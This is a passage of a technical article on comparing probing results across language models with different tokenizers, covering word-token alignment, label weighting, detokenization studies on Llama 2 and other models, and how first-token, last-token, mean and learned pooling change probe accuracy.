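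*SimpleOPD* (2026), another distillation method, is stricter and keeps only pairs of single tokens that cover exactly the same text. It drops partial overlaps because there is no unique way to divide one token's probability among several others. In the "talossa" example with two tokens on each side, it would drop the whole word.

Chunks give both models the same number of units, but the researcher still has to align them with the treebank to get word labels. A chunk can be part of a word, like "ssa", or several words if one tokenizer merges across spaces. The spans also need to treat spaces the same way. In the example, GPT-2's span for "cat" starts at position 3 and BERT's would start at position 4, so the researcher has to trim the spaces first for the two tokens to share a starting point.

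### Labelling one token, every token or the whole word

Once each token has a word number, the researcher has three ways to use the labels:

- First-token labels: the first token of each word gets the label, and the probe ignores the rest.
- Copied labels: every token gets the label of its word and counts as a separate example.
- Word vectors: a pooling rule combines the word's tokens into one vector, and the word counts as one example.

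According to *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), researchers who train models to label words typically either label only the first token of each word or copy the word's label to all of its tokens. Labeling only the first token gives the same examples as first-token pooling, so it has the same problems with endings. Copying the label introduces another confound, because it weights each word by its number of tokens.

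Suppose probes on two models are tested on the same 100 words. Each probe gets 57 of the 60 common words and 20 of the 40 rare words right, so both have a per-word accuracy of 77%. Both tokenizers leave the common words whole, but tokenizer A splits each rare word into two tokens and tokenizer B splits it into four. For simplicity, assume that a probe gets either all of a word's tokens right or none.

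| | Tokens | Correct tokens | Accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer A | 60 + 80 = 140 | 57 + 40 = 97 | 69.3% |
| Tokenizer B | 60 + 160 = 220 | 57 + 80 = 137 | 62.3% |

With copied labels, model A leads by seven points although the two probes succeed on exactly the same number of words of each kind. In general, if m is a word's number of tokens and c is 1 for a word the probe gets right and 0 otherwise, then

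accuracy per token = accuracy per word + Cov(m, c) / mean(m)

Cov(m, c) is the covariance, which is negative when the probe does worse on words with more tokens. The distortion disappears only if the number of tokens is unrelated to whether the probe gets the word right. This is unlikely, because tokenizers split rare words more often than common ones. Accuracy per token can also be higher than accuracy per word. If the probes got 95% of the rare words right and 50% of the common ones, perhaps because rare words have more regular endings, accuracy would be 68% per word, but 75.7% per token for A and 82.7% per token for B.

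Copying labels also affects how the probe is trained. A word with four tokens contributes four rows to the matrix X in the ridge regression above, so it counts more in the fit than words with fewer tokens. The extra rows also make a fixed penalty λ weaker relative to the error term. If the researcher splits the data by token instead of by word, tokens from one word can end up in both the training and test sets.

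*TPA* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements in generated text, copies each word's part-of-speech tag to all of its tokens. In its example, "modification" becomes "modi" and "fication", both tagged as nouns. The method then averages a set of scores over all tokens with the same tag, so "modification" counts twice in the noun average and a one-token noun counts once.

One remedy is to copy each word's label to its tokens for training but measure accuracy per word. *Learning to Explain* (2026) does this for the task of marking the important words in a text, giving each word the highest score among its tokens. All the baseline methods in that study use BERT's tokenizer, so they all split a given word into the same number of tokens. In a comparison across tokenizers, taking the highest score would make the number of tokens a confound again. If each token of an unimportant word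 independently has a 5% chance of a high score, the word is wrongly marked as important 5% of the time when it has one token and 18.5% of the time when it has four.

Averaging over tokens causes a similar problem with probabilities. *Ask a Local* (2025) compares models by perplexity, which is high when a model gives the text a low probability. The later tokens of a word are usually easy to predict from the first, so averaging over tokens would make a model that splits words into more tokens look better. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) points out that averaging log-probabilities over k tokens gives only 1/k of their sum. The sum is the right choice there because a word's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Activation vectors do not add up this way, so methods that transfer probabilities correctly between tokenizers do not show how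 a probe should combine vectors.

Using one vector per word avoids the weighting problem, because each word is one example in training and testing, whatever the tokenizer. But the comparison then depends on the rule for pooling token vectors into word vectors.

### Words and tokens that do not fit together

Some mismatches remain whichever procedure the researcher uses, most clearly when a token contains more than one word. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) reports that an automatic tagger found only a few entries in model vocabularies that might contain a word boundary, but SuperBPE and similar algorithms create such tokens on purpose. If "(space)of the" is one token, the majority rule assigns it to "the", which has three of its five letters, and leaves "of" with no token. The researcher could instead use the same vector for both words, but a probe that reads only this vector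 would make the same prediction for both, so it could get at most one right if their labels differ.

Contractions cause the same problem in ordinary tokenizers. Treebanks divide "we'll" into a pronoun, "we", and an auxiliary, "'ll". GPT-2's tokenizer splits it in the same place, but when BLOOM's keeps the contraction whole, the token gets the label of "'ll", which has three characters to the pronoun's two, and the pronoun is missing from BLOOM's test set. GPT-2 splits "don't" one letter later than the treebank does, so its token "don" is matched to "do", and only "'t" is left to represent "n't".

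Sometimes a labelled word has no letters of its own. German treebanks analyse "im" (in the) as the two words "in" and "dem", and no part of "im" corresponds to "dem" alone. Researchers usually have to leave such words out. This affects every tokenizer equally, so the test covers fewer words but doesn't favour any model.

A byte token can be smaller than a character. A tokenizer with byte-level fallback may split one emoji into four tokens, none of which can be displayed alone, so a researcher cannot find them by searching for their text in the sentence. Offsets still work if the tokenizer gives each of the four tokens the span of the whole character. Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues avoid the problem by decoding a complete chunk at once. Yang, Guo and colleagues had the problem at the edges of their texts, which came in rows of 1,024 tokens and could begin or end mid-character. They decoded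 each row and tokenized it again so that the tokens matched the text the tagger had received.

Unicode normalization can shift the offsets of all later text. Each time Qwen 3's tokenizer merges a letter with its combining accent, the text becomes one character shorter. If word positions come from the original text but token offsets come from the normalized text, two such accents before "The cat" make the span of "(space)cat" cover "he c" in the original, so the token is assigned to "The". Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues avoid this by taking all offsets from the original text and normalizing only when they check whether two chunks match.

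Truncation removes more words from some models' input than from others'. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa both accept 512 tokens, including two special markers. At the Finnish fertilities given above, the remaining 510 tokens hold about 220 words for mBERT and 274 for XLM-RoBERTa. On long documents, mBERT's probe would therefore receive a fifth fewer words than XLM-RoBERTa's. Truncation may also split a word, and last-token pooling would then use a token from the middle of that word. Single sentences are rarely long enough to be truncated.

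### How many dropped words to report

Because of these failures, two probes can have different test words even though the researcher started from the same sentences. *SimpleOPD* reports the share of the student's tokens that found a partner in the teacher's tokenization. Researchers comparing probes should similarly report the share of labelled words that the alignment dropped for every model, even when that share is small.

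The share shows how much the dropped words could matter. If a probe has accuracy a on the words it kept and the alignment dropped a share d, its accuracy on all the words would be somewhere between

(1 − d) × a and (1 − d) × a + d

With a = 90% and d = 2%, the range is 88.2 to 90.2%. With d = 8%, it is 82.8 to 90.8%. How large a share of words can be dropped harmlessly depends on the gap between the models. A loss of 2% is unimportant if one model leads by fifteen points, but it could account for a lead of one point. The researcher can remove this uncertainty by scoring both probes only on the words that both alignments kept, although the result then applies only to those words.

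The total share of words lost can hide losses concentrated in one label. If a tokenizer merges contractions such as "we'll", most of the words lost are pronouns, yet the total might still be below 1%. It is therefore better to also report the share lost for each label and the reason, such as truncation or a token that spans two words.

Some researchers keep the words they cannot align and give them a special label. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) attaches part-of-speech tags to the first GPT-2 token of each word and marks tokens without a match as "X", for "other". A model whose tokenizer fits the treebank worse gets more "X" tokens. These may be easy to recognise, so if they count towards the probe's accuracy, alignment failures could raise the model's score.

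## Where a model holds a word that has been split

After a researcher labels the tokens "talo" and "ssa" as "inessive", the score still depends on which vectors the probe reads. The model combines the tokens over several layers, so some vectors contain only part of the word. The model's architecture determines which vectors these are.

### Which tokens receive the rest of the word

A layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other tokens into each token's vector. The MLP, a small neural network, then transforms each token's vector by itself. The layer adds the output of both parts to the vector it started from. Leaving out some details, attention adds the following to the vector of token t:

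aₜ = Σₛ wₜₛ V hₛ

Here hₛ is the vector of token s, V is a matrix that selects information from it, and the weight wₜₛ sets how much of that information reaches token t. The sum runs over every token in the text in a bidirectional model such as BERT, but only over token t and the tokens before it in a left-to-right model such as Llama.

In a left-to-right model, only the vector of a word's last token can contain information from all the word's tokens. In talo + ssa, for example, the vector of "talo" contains no information from the case ending "ssa" at any layer.

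Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. A left-to-right model cannot add facts about Seattle to the vector of "Space" alone, because the text might continue with "Station". But they note that after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower. The first tokens of a distinctive name can therefore represent much of its meaning.

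In BERT the first token of a split word isn't necessarily the best one to read, even though it can receive information from the rest of the word. Garí Soler and colleagues averaged the token vectors of English words that have no prefixes or suffixes, leaving out either the first or the last token. They checked how well the similarity between two words' vectors matched the similarity of their meanings. For nouns with a single meaning, leaving out the first token gave better results than leaving out the last in all four comparisons. The results for verbs and for nouns with several meanings were mixed.

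### Evidence for detokenization

Detokenization is the process by which a model assembles a split word's tokens into one word-level representation. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for it in Llama 2 7B. They took 10,000 English words that the model's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each token in its usual position, so "ing" stayed at the end. They then tested whether a simple probe could tell words from nonwords by comparing a token's vector with its four nearest neighbours in the training data.

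When the probe read the last token, its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. When it read the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens, it reached only 61%. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model recognises whole words and not just common sequences of tokens. The comparison doesn't fully settle this, because the second-to-last token's vector reflects one token fewer, which would also make common sequences harder to detect. Either way, a probe that reads this token misses most of the signal.

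Kaplan and colleagues also tested which word the last token's vector represents. They took words that have their own token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they looked for the vocabulary entry whose starting vector was closest to the last token's vector. At layer 15, that entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases. The share fell in later layers, possibly because those layers prepare the prediction of the next token. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B showed similar trends.

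Words that the tokenizer always splits have no starting vector of their own, so this comparison is impossible for them. Kaplan and colleagues instead inserted the vector of the word's last token into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it did not produce the complete word with a vector from any layer. The model may never assemble these words in the last token, or it may represent them in a form that this method cannot recover.

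Attention and the MLP both help a model reassemble a split word. In 5,571 two-token words, the last token's attention to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. To test the MLP, the researchers split words such as "eating" into stem and suffix and removed the MLP outputs that resembled the complete word, which appeared in about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could identify from the last token dropped from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect.

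### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues expected the vector of the last token in a name or split word to store the identities of the tokens before it. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using a random sample of 428,000 tokens. Each probe took a token's vector and predicted that token, one of the three before it, or the next one. They then tested the probes on the last tokens of names and split words.

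Contrary to their expectations, Feucht and colleagues found that in early layers, at around layer 10, the last token's vector lost information about both the earlier tokens and the last token itself. The first and middle tokens of names showed no comparable loss. The researchers interpret the last token's loss as a side effect of detokenization, in which a representation of the whole word replaces information about its parts.

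To find other sequences that a model treats as units, they turned erasure into a score. Let δ(a, b) be the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that a probe reading token a's vector assigns to the correct nearby token b. For a two-token word t₁t₂ that follows the tokens y and x, in that order, the score is

ψ = [δ(t₂, t₂) + δ(t₂, t₁) − δ(t₂, x) − δ(t₁, x) − δ(t₁, y)] / 5

The score rises when the last token's vector loses information about the word's own tokens, and falls when the vectors lose information about tokens outside the word. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, and 44.9% of them were split words or names. It found about 900 for Llama 3, and only 5% of those were split words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists". Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, so two models in the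 same family may assemble different kinds of units. But the method missed more than 98% of the split words in both models, so a low score is not evidence that a model has failed to assemble a word.

Erasure may make it harder for a last-token probe to succeed by memorising the vector of "ssa", because the token is harder to identify in the middle layers. The shortcut may still work, though, because a vector could lose the exact token and still contain enough information to identify the ending. The erasure probes for Llama 2 had to choose among 32,000 tokens, whereas a Finnish case probe chooses among about a dozen cases.

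### How Llama 2 assembles two tokens

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* examines the process in more detail. The researchers took 8,933 English words that have their own token in Llama 2 7B and forced them into two tokens. They measured success by comparing the last token's vector, a, with the vector of the unsplit word, b, near the end of the model:

canonicity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Canonicity also predicts whether the model's most likely next token will be the same as for the unsplit word. It was the same for 78% of splits in the fifth with the highest canonicity and 24% in the lowest fifth.

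The model's predictions for what follows "advanced" depended on how the word was split. When the researchers split it into ad + vanced, the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into advance + d, which keeps the stem intact, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Similarly, sh + own worked for "shown" but show + n did not. The researchers chose such examples for their contrast, so most words probably differ less between splits.

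To find which parts of the model were responsible, they used activation patching: they copied an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and observed how the result changed. They paired a successful split with a failed one that shared a token. If the two splits share their last token, any difference must reach that position through attention. If the splits share their first token, attention delivers almost the same information in both runs, so the difference must come from how the MLP processes the last token.

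The researchers measured how far a patch moved the failed run towards the word in the successful one:

share of gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

All three terms are similarities to the unsplit form of the successful word. On average, failed runs started at 0.43 and successful runs reached 0.95, so a patch that raised the similarity to 0.69 would close half the gap.

| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split | Gap closed by Layer 1 attention | Gap closed by Layer 1 MLP |
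|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or | err + or | 53% | 28% or less |
| First | fo + lder | fo + od | 1% | 53% |

Attention therefore carries information about the first token to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the last token. For pairs with the same last token, patching had no effect before Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero). Patching Layer 1 attention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words, but only 6.2% for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". The mechanism is therefore much more important for assembling words than for combining neighbouring words in general.

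Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble in the last token. When the researchers patched the last token's whole vector one layer at a time, the patch closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-token words and by Layer 6 for six-token words. The third token added about three layers, and each further token added less than one. The middle tokens relay information from the first token. When the researchers replaced the vectors of all the middle tokens in five-token words at Layer 2 with those from a failed run, canonicity fell by 21%.

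All these words have a single-token form, because measuring canonicity requires one for comparison. The study therefore leaves out words that tokenizers always split, such as rare words, technical terms and many names. These words cause the most trouble in a probe comparison. The forced splits may be harder for the model than natural ones because it rarely or never saw them in training, but they may also be easier because the words are common. Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with naturally split words suggests that the process extends to many of these words but not all.

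### Several layers at which a word is "assembled"

The experiments on Llama 2 7B give different answers about when the word is complete.

| Study | Test | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| *Inside the LLM Word Factory* | Patching the last token's vector closes 80% of the gap (two-token words) | 2 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | The model can repeat a naturally split word from the vector | 5 to 7 |
| Feucht and colleagues | The separate tokens have become hard to identify | about 10 |
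| Kaplan and colleagues | A probe best separates words from nonwords | 13 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | The vector best matches the starting vector of the unsplit word | 15 |

These results are compatible because the tests require different things. At layer 2, the vector contains enough information for later layers to finish the word, while the test at layer 15 requires the vector to resemble the model's own entry for that word. A probe can succeed between these layers or before them, depending on the label.

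How much a probe depends on detokenization varies with the label it predicts. In Finnish, the token "ssa" suggests the inessive case even before the model has combined any tokens. But if a tokenizer splits "kissa" (cat) into ki + ssa, the last token's vector can show that these letters are not a case ending only if it includes information from "ki". A probe for the dictionary form depends even more on detokenization, because "ssa" alone contains no information about whether the noun is "talo" or "auto". Layer 0 of the same model may therefore be good enough for most of a case task but useless for a dictionary-form task.

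### Position encoding

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* repeated the patching experiments on twelve models from eight families. All twelve used attention to bring information to the last token and the MLP to combine it, but the number of layers this took varied with position encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens.

Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, have one trained vector for each position in the text and add it to the token's starting vector. Models with rotary position encoding (RoPE), such as Llama, instead rotate the vectors that determine attention weights. For one pair of numbers from the vectors q (of token t) and k (of token s), the contribution to the attention score is

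|q| |k| cos(φ + (t − s)θ)

where φ is the angle between the two pairs before rotation and θ is a fixed step. The positions enter only through their difference, t − s, so attention can directly favour the previous token wherever it is in the text. ALiBi, which BLOOM uses, also works with distances, but does so by lowering the scores of tokens that are further away.

The table gives the first layer at which patching closed at least 80% of the gap.

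| Model | Position encoding | Number of layers | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
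| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The researchers summarise the difference as 1 to 5 layers with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned absolute positions. They suggest that a model with absolute positions needs the extra layers because it first has to work out which token comes directly before another. They did not test this explanation.

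The study compares existing models, so other differences between the two groups could contribute. The groups overlap in model size, depth and training text. The tokenizer is harder to rule out, because all five models with learned absolute positions use GPT-2's tokenizer and GPT-J is the only rotary model that does. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share that tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile, a text collection, but GPT-J reached the threshold for two-token words at Layer 1 and GPT-Neo at Layer 5. Models with the same tokenizer can therefore assemble a word at different depths.

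### Families also combine tokens differently

Position encoding is probably not the only source of variation. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, compared six models from five families, all of which use rotary encoding. They chose 3,432 English words that are single tokens in all six models and can also be split into two tokens from each model's vocabulary. They ran each word's two parts through the model separately, added their vectors, and tested how closely the sum matched the whole word's vector.

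The match did not have to be direct. If X contains the sums and Y the whole-word vectors, with one column per word, they looked for the matrix

W* = argmin ‖WX − Y‖

among matrices that only rotate or reflect the vectors. They fitted W* on 2,745 words. For each of the other 687 words, they checked whether the transformed sum was closer to the vector of the correct word than to that of any other. Addition worked better than multiplying the vectors or taking their difference, but how well it worked varied by family.

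| Models | Parts run separately | Parts run together |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 | good match across the layers | similar pattern, generally better |
| Falcon, Qwen 2.5 | good match in early layers, worse in later ones | better in later layers |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | moderate match at the input embeddings, little afterwards | good match in the middle layers |

The results for parts processed together are more relevant to a probe, because a real sentence contains all the tokens of a word. The Llama models need attention between the two parts before the sum resembles the whole word, while Aya and Gemma do not need it. The same three groups appeared in the base versions of the models, before instruction tuning. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the groups, but developers disclose too little about that data for anyone to check.

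A probe can succeed even when the match is poor. Peng and colleagues also trained probes on the sums to distinguish root words, such as "dog", from words with several parts, such as "prepared". All six models had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 80% throughout their layers, compared with about 56% for random guessing. For word length, however, accuracy fell in the middle layers and rose again near the end, and the pattern followed the three groups. A comparison across families may therefore be fair for one label and misleading for another at the same layer.

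### Split and whole words in the same layer

Even within one model, split and whole words can be at different stages. Garí Soler and colleagues tested this with SPLIT-SIM, the dataset of English word pairs described above, which also includes verbs. They averaged each word's vectors over ten sentences, then correlated the similarity of each pair's vectors with the pair's similarity score from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning.

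With BERT and nouns of one meaning, the best correlation was 0.49 when both words were whole, 0.41 when one was split and 0.43 when both were split. In a smaller set with similar word frequencies, the figures were 0.52, 0.47 and 0.44, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain the lower correlations with split words. For nouns with several meanings, however, the correlation was higher when both words were split (0.41) than when both were whole (0.38).

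For the other types of words, pairs with split words started out worse than whole pairs in BERT's early layers, then improved faster. The best layer usually differed between whole, mixed and split pairs. XLNet showed the same tendencies, as did ELECTRA, which uses BERT's tokenizer. CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds one starting vector per word from its letters, was much more stable across layers. This suggests that splitting contributes to the differences in the best layer.

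Garí Soler and colleagues also found that splits which preserve a word's root usually gave better results than splits which cut through it. The failure of advance + d need not contradict this, since a linguistically sensible split is of little help if it was rare in the model's training data. The "advanced" example used a forced split without any context, whereas Garí Soler and colleagues used the tokenizers' normal splits and ran the words in real sentences.

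The vectors of two split words also tend to be more similar than those of two whole words, even when their meanings are no closer. This can mislead a classifier trained only on whole words. One such classifier used the similarity of two vectors to decide whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. When researchers applied it to BERT's split words, it recognised a difference in meaning in only 18 of 97 cases. A model whose tokenizer splits more of the test words could therefore have lower accuracy even if it distinguishes the meanings equally well.

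### What a single layer can hide

OPT 6.7B and Llama 2 7B have the same number of layers and the same vector length. At layer 6, Llama 2 has passed the 80% threshold for words of up to six tokens, but OPT has not passed it even for two-token words. A last-token probe at this layer therefore reads assembled words in Llama 2 but partly assembled words in OPT, even though the relative depth is the same.

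Comparing models at the same relative depth can also create a difference that using the same layer number would avoid. All three Pythia models in the study pass the threshold for two-token words at Layer 3, even though one has 16 layers and another has 32. A researcher who probed these two models an eighth of the way through would use Layer 2 of the 16-layer model and Layer 4 of the 32-layer model, and only the 32-layer model would have passed the threshold.

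A simple calculation shows how this can affect a probe's score. Suppose that a share r of the test words is split, and that a probe has accuracy a on whole or assembled words and u on words the model has not yet assembled. If one model has assembled all the words at the chosen layer and the other has assembled none of the split ones, the gap between their scores is

r × (a − u)

With r = 40%, a = 90% and u = 60%, the gap is 12 percentage points, although both models might represent the words equally well a few layers later. The gap would be larger in a language where more words are split. Splitting a word into more tokens can also delay its assembly, so a model with a finer tokenizer could be at a disadvantage in early layers even if the two architectures are identical.

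Every model in the table has passed the threshold for words of two to four tokens by halfway through its layers, except BLOOM with four-token words. The risk from unfinished detokenization is therefore greatest for probes of early layers. Probes of late layers have a different problem, because the word becomes harder to identify from its last token as the model prepares its next prediction. Matching layers by number or relative depth doesn't control for either problem.

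## How first-token, last-token and mean pooling change probe results

A probe can miss a word that the model has already assembled by the chosen layer, because the pooling rule determines which tokens' vectors the probe receives. Ács and colleagues measured this effect by changing the rule while keeping the model, layer and sentences fixed. On Finnish noun case, a probe on mBERT classified 33.0% of the test words correctly with first-token pooling and 90.7% with last-token pooling.

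### Nine rules at one layer

Besides first-token, last-token and mean pooling, the experiment included six other rules:

- Sum: adds the tokens' vectors without dividing by the number of tokens.
- Maximum: takes the highest value in each position of the vectors.
- Last two: joins the vectors of the last two tokens into one vector of double length.
- First and last: calculates w h₁ + (1 − w) hₘ, with a weight w that is trained together with the probe.
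- Attention: uses a small network to give each token a weight, then takes the weighted average.
- LSTM: uses a small recurrent network that reads the tokens' vectors in order, in both directions, and produces one vector.

The 14 grammatical tasks covered Arabic, Czech, English, Finnish, French and German, with 200 test sentences each. The researchers also tested part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition in these languages and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They trained every probe three times from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

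They ran first-token and last-token pooling at every layer, but compared all nine rules only at Layer 6. To choose this layer, they averaged the layer numbers for each task, weighted by accuracy:

average layer = Σ i × A(i) / Σ A(i)

The average layer number, weighted by the probe's accuracy at each layer on the development data, was close to 6 for almost every task. It would be exactly 6 if accuracy were the same at the input embeddings (layer 0) and all 12 layers, so this result doesn't show that Layer 6 is the best layer for either model.

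### Tasks, languages and layers

The table gives mBERT's accuracy in percent on six of the 14 grammatical tasks.

| Task | First | Last | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| German noun gender | 60.5 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| French verb form | 95.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
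| Arabic noun case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |

Last-token pooling beat first-token pooling on 13 of the 14 tasks with both models. The differences were largest in Finnish and Czech, which have the richest systems of endings in the sample. mBERT is bidirectional, so by Layer 6 the first token's vector could contain information about the ending. But the small probe recovered little of that information, and with Czech adjectives it did only slightly better than guessing among three genders.

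Arabic noun case was the exception for both models. Ács and colleagues suggest this is because modern Arabic often drops its case endings. The first token is closest to the preceding word, which may be a preposition that reveals the case. None of the languages in the sample relies mainly on prefixes, so last-token pooling may do worse in a language like Swahili.

Almost all the words in these tasks were split. Only 4.0% of the test words were whole for mBERT and 5.5% for XLM-RoBERTa, which is far below the share in ordinary text. Part-of-speech tagging, by contrast, counts every word in the sentence. If two rules do equally well on whole words, then

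gap on all words = share of split words × gap on split words

mBERT's English tagging accuracy was 95.5% with first-token pooling and 95.7% with last-token pooling. Since its tokenizer splits 14.3% of English words, this small gap corresponds to about 1.4 points on split words. In Korean, the accuracies were 84.8% and 93.6%, which corresponds to 11.6 points on split words.

Pooling matters less for part of speech, and unsplit words, which are unaffected by the choice of pooling rule, don't fully explain why. mBERT's tokenizer splits two-thirds of Finnish words, yet the two pooling rules gave tagging accuracies of 90.1% and 90.2%. The context and the stem often reveal that a word is a noun, but less often its case.

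Pooling mattered even less for named-entity recognition. For a given model and language, the best and worst of the nine rules never differed by more than 1.8 points. First-token pooling was usually slightly better than last-token pooling. mBERT beat XLM-RoBERTa by 1.1 to 4.8 points in all nine languages, whichever rule was used.

The advantage of last-token pooling shrank from the lower layers to the higher ones. In the lower layers, probes for Finnish noun case were up to eight times as accurate with last-token pooling as with first-token pooling. One would expect this if a bidirectional model gradually spreads information about the ending to the word's other tokens.

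### How the gap between two models changes

The next table shows how many points XLM-RoBERTa was ahead of mBERT under six of the rules. Negative numbers mean that mBERT was ahead.

| Rule | Finnish noun case | French noun gender | German noun case | Average of 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.6 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Last | 3.7 | −3.2 | −5.9 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 7.6 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 1.8 |
| Maximum | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
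| Attention | 2.1 | 0.0 | −5.7 | 0.7 |
| LSTM | 3.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

When the same layer of the two models was probed for Finnish case, XLM-RoBERTa led by 49.6% to 33.0% with first-token pooling and by 96.0% to 93.9% with attention pooling. The gap between the models was therefore about eight times as large with first-token pooling as with attention pooling.

On French noun gender, the rule changed which model was ahead. XLM-RoBERTa led by 93.3% to 88.3% with first-token pooling, and mBERT led by 96.7% to 93.5% with last-token pooling. With only 200 test items, however, leads of this size could be due to chance. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ on n items, the standard error of the difference is about

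√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

This gives 2.9 points for the first-token and 2.2 points for the last-token comparison. The 95% margins are roughly twice as large, so the ranges are −0.6 to 10.6 points for XLM-RoBERTa's lead and −1.0 to 7.4 points for mBERT's. Both ranges include zero, so this reversal is not reliable on its own.

The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models labelled the same words. A researcher with the individual answers could count the words that only one model got right, which would probably give a more precise result. Random starting weights add further uncertainty, and Ács and colleagues report only that the standard deviation between training runs stayed below 6 points on the grammatical tasks.

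The leader also changed between first-token and last-token pooling in three other tasks, including German noun case. In two of these tasks, the lead under one of the two pooling rules was only 0.1 points. Averaged over all 14 tasks, XLM-RoBERTa led under all nine rules, but its lead was statistically significant only with max and sum pooling. The average depends heavily on the two Finnish tasks. Without them, XLM-RoBERTa would lead by 0.7 points with first-token pooling, but mBERT would lead by 0.4 with last-token pooling.

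The part-of-speech results show more clearly how the tokenizer can change a comparison. In Chinese, mBERT scored 95.3% and XLM-RoBERTa 92.6% with first-token pooling, but both scored 95.3% with last-token pooling. The likely cause is the symbol that XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer adds to mark the start of a word. In Chinese, this symbol is usually a separate token, so first-token pooling selects it instead of the word's text.

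In Japanese, where the symbol is separate even more often, mBERT led by 0.5 points with first-token pooling, and XLM-RoBERTa led by 0.7 with last-token pooling. These tests cover every word in many sentences, so chance affects them less than the French example. With 10,000 test words, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points. The Japanese reversal is still small, but unlike the French one, it has a known cause.

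Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three pooling rules, especially in languages other than English.

### Why averaging may penalise finer splits

Mean pooling uses every token, so it may seem neutral between tokenizers. For a linear probe, however, it can weaken the evidence from an ending when a word has many tokens. If w contains the probe's weights for one class, that class's score is

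w · v = (w · h₁ + w · h₂ + … + w · hₘ) / m

Suppose that only the last token contains evidence for the class, which contributes s to the sum, and that each token also contributes random noise with a standard deviation of σ. After averaging, the evidence is s/m and the noise is σ/√m, so the ratio between them is

s / (σ√m)

The ratio for a four-token word is half that for a one-token word. A model whose tokenizer splits words into more tokens would then score lower even if its last tokens contained equally good evidence.

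The results of Ács and colleagues fit this pattern, though their probe was not linear. Switching from last-token to mean pooling lowered mBERT's score by 2.2 points on average and XLM-RoBERTa's by 0.7. mBERT's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than XLM-RoBERTa's in four of the six languages with grammatical tasks. But XLM-RoBERTa did slightly better on Finnish case with mean pooling (95.7%) than with last-token pooling (94.4%), so its earlier tokens probably added useful information, contrary to the assumption that only the last token matters.

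### Learned pooling and larger probes

With learned pooling, the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which token matters. In the attention rule of Ács and colleagues, a small network gives each token i a score, and the scores become weights that add up to 1:

sᵢ = W₂ ReLU(W₁hᵢ + b₁) + b₂

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

v = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₘhₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ together with the probe. The same network scores the tokens of every word, so it can handle words of any length.

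The attention rule had the best average accuracy on the grammatical tasks, with 87.5% for mBERT and 88.2% for XLM-RoBERTa. It gave the highest weight to the last token in more than 80% of the test words. Arabic noun case was the only task in which it favored another token more often, giving the first token the highest weight in 60% of the words. The learned weights therefore matched the pattern that the fixed rules had shown.

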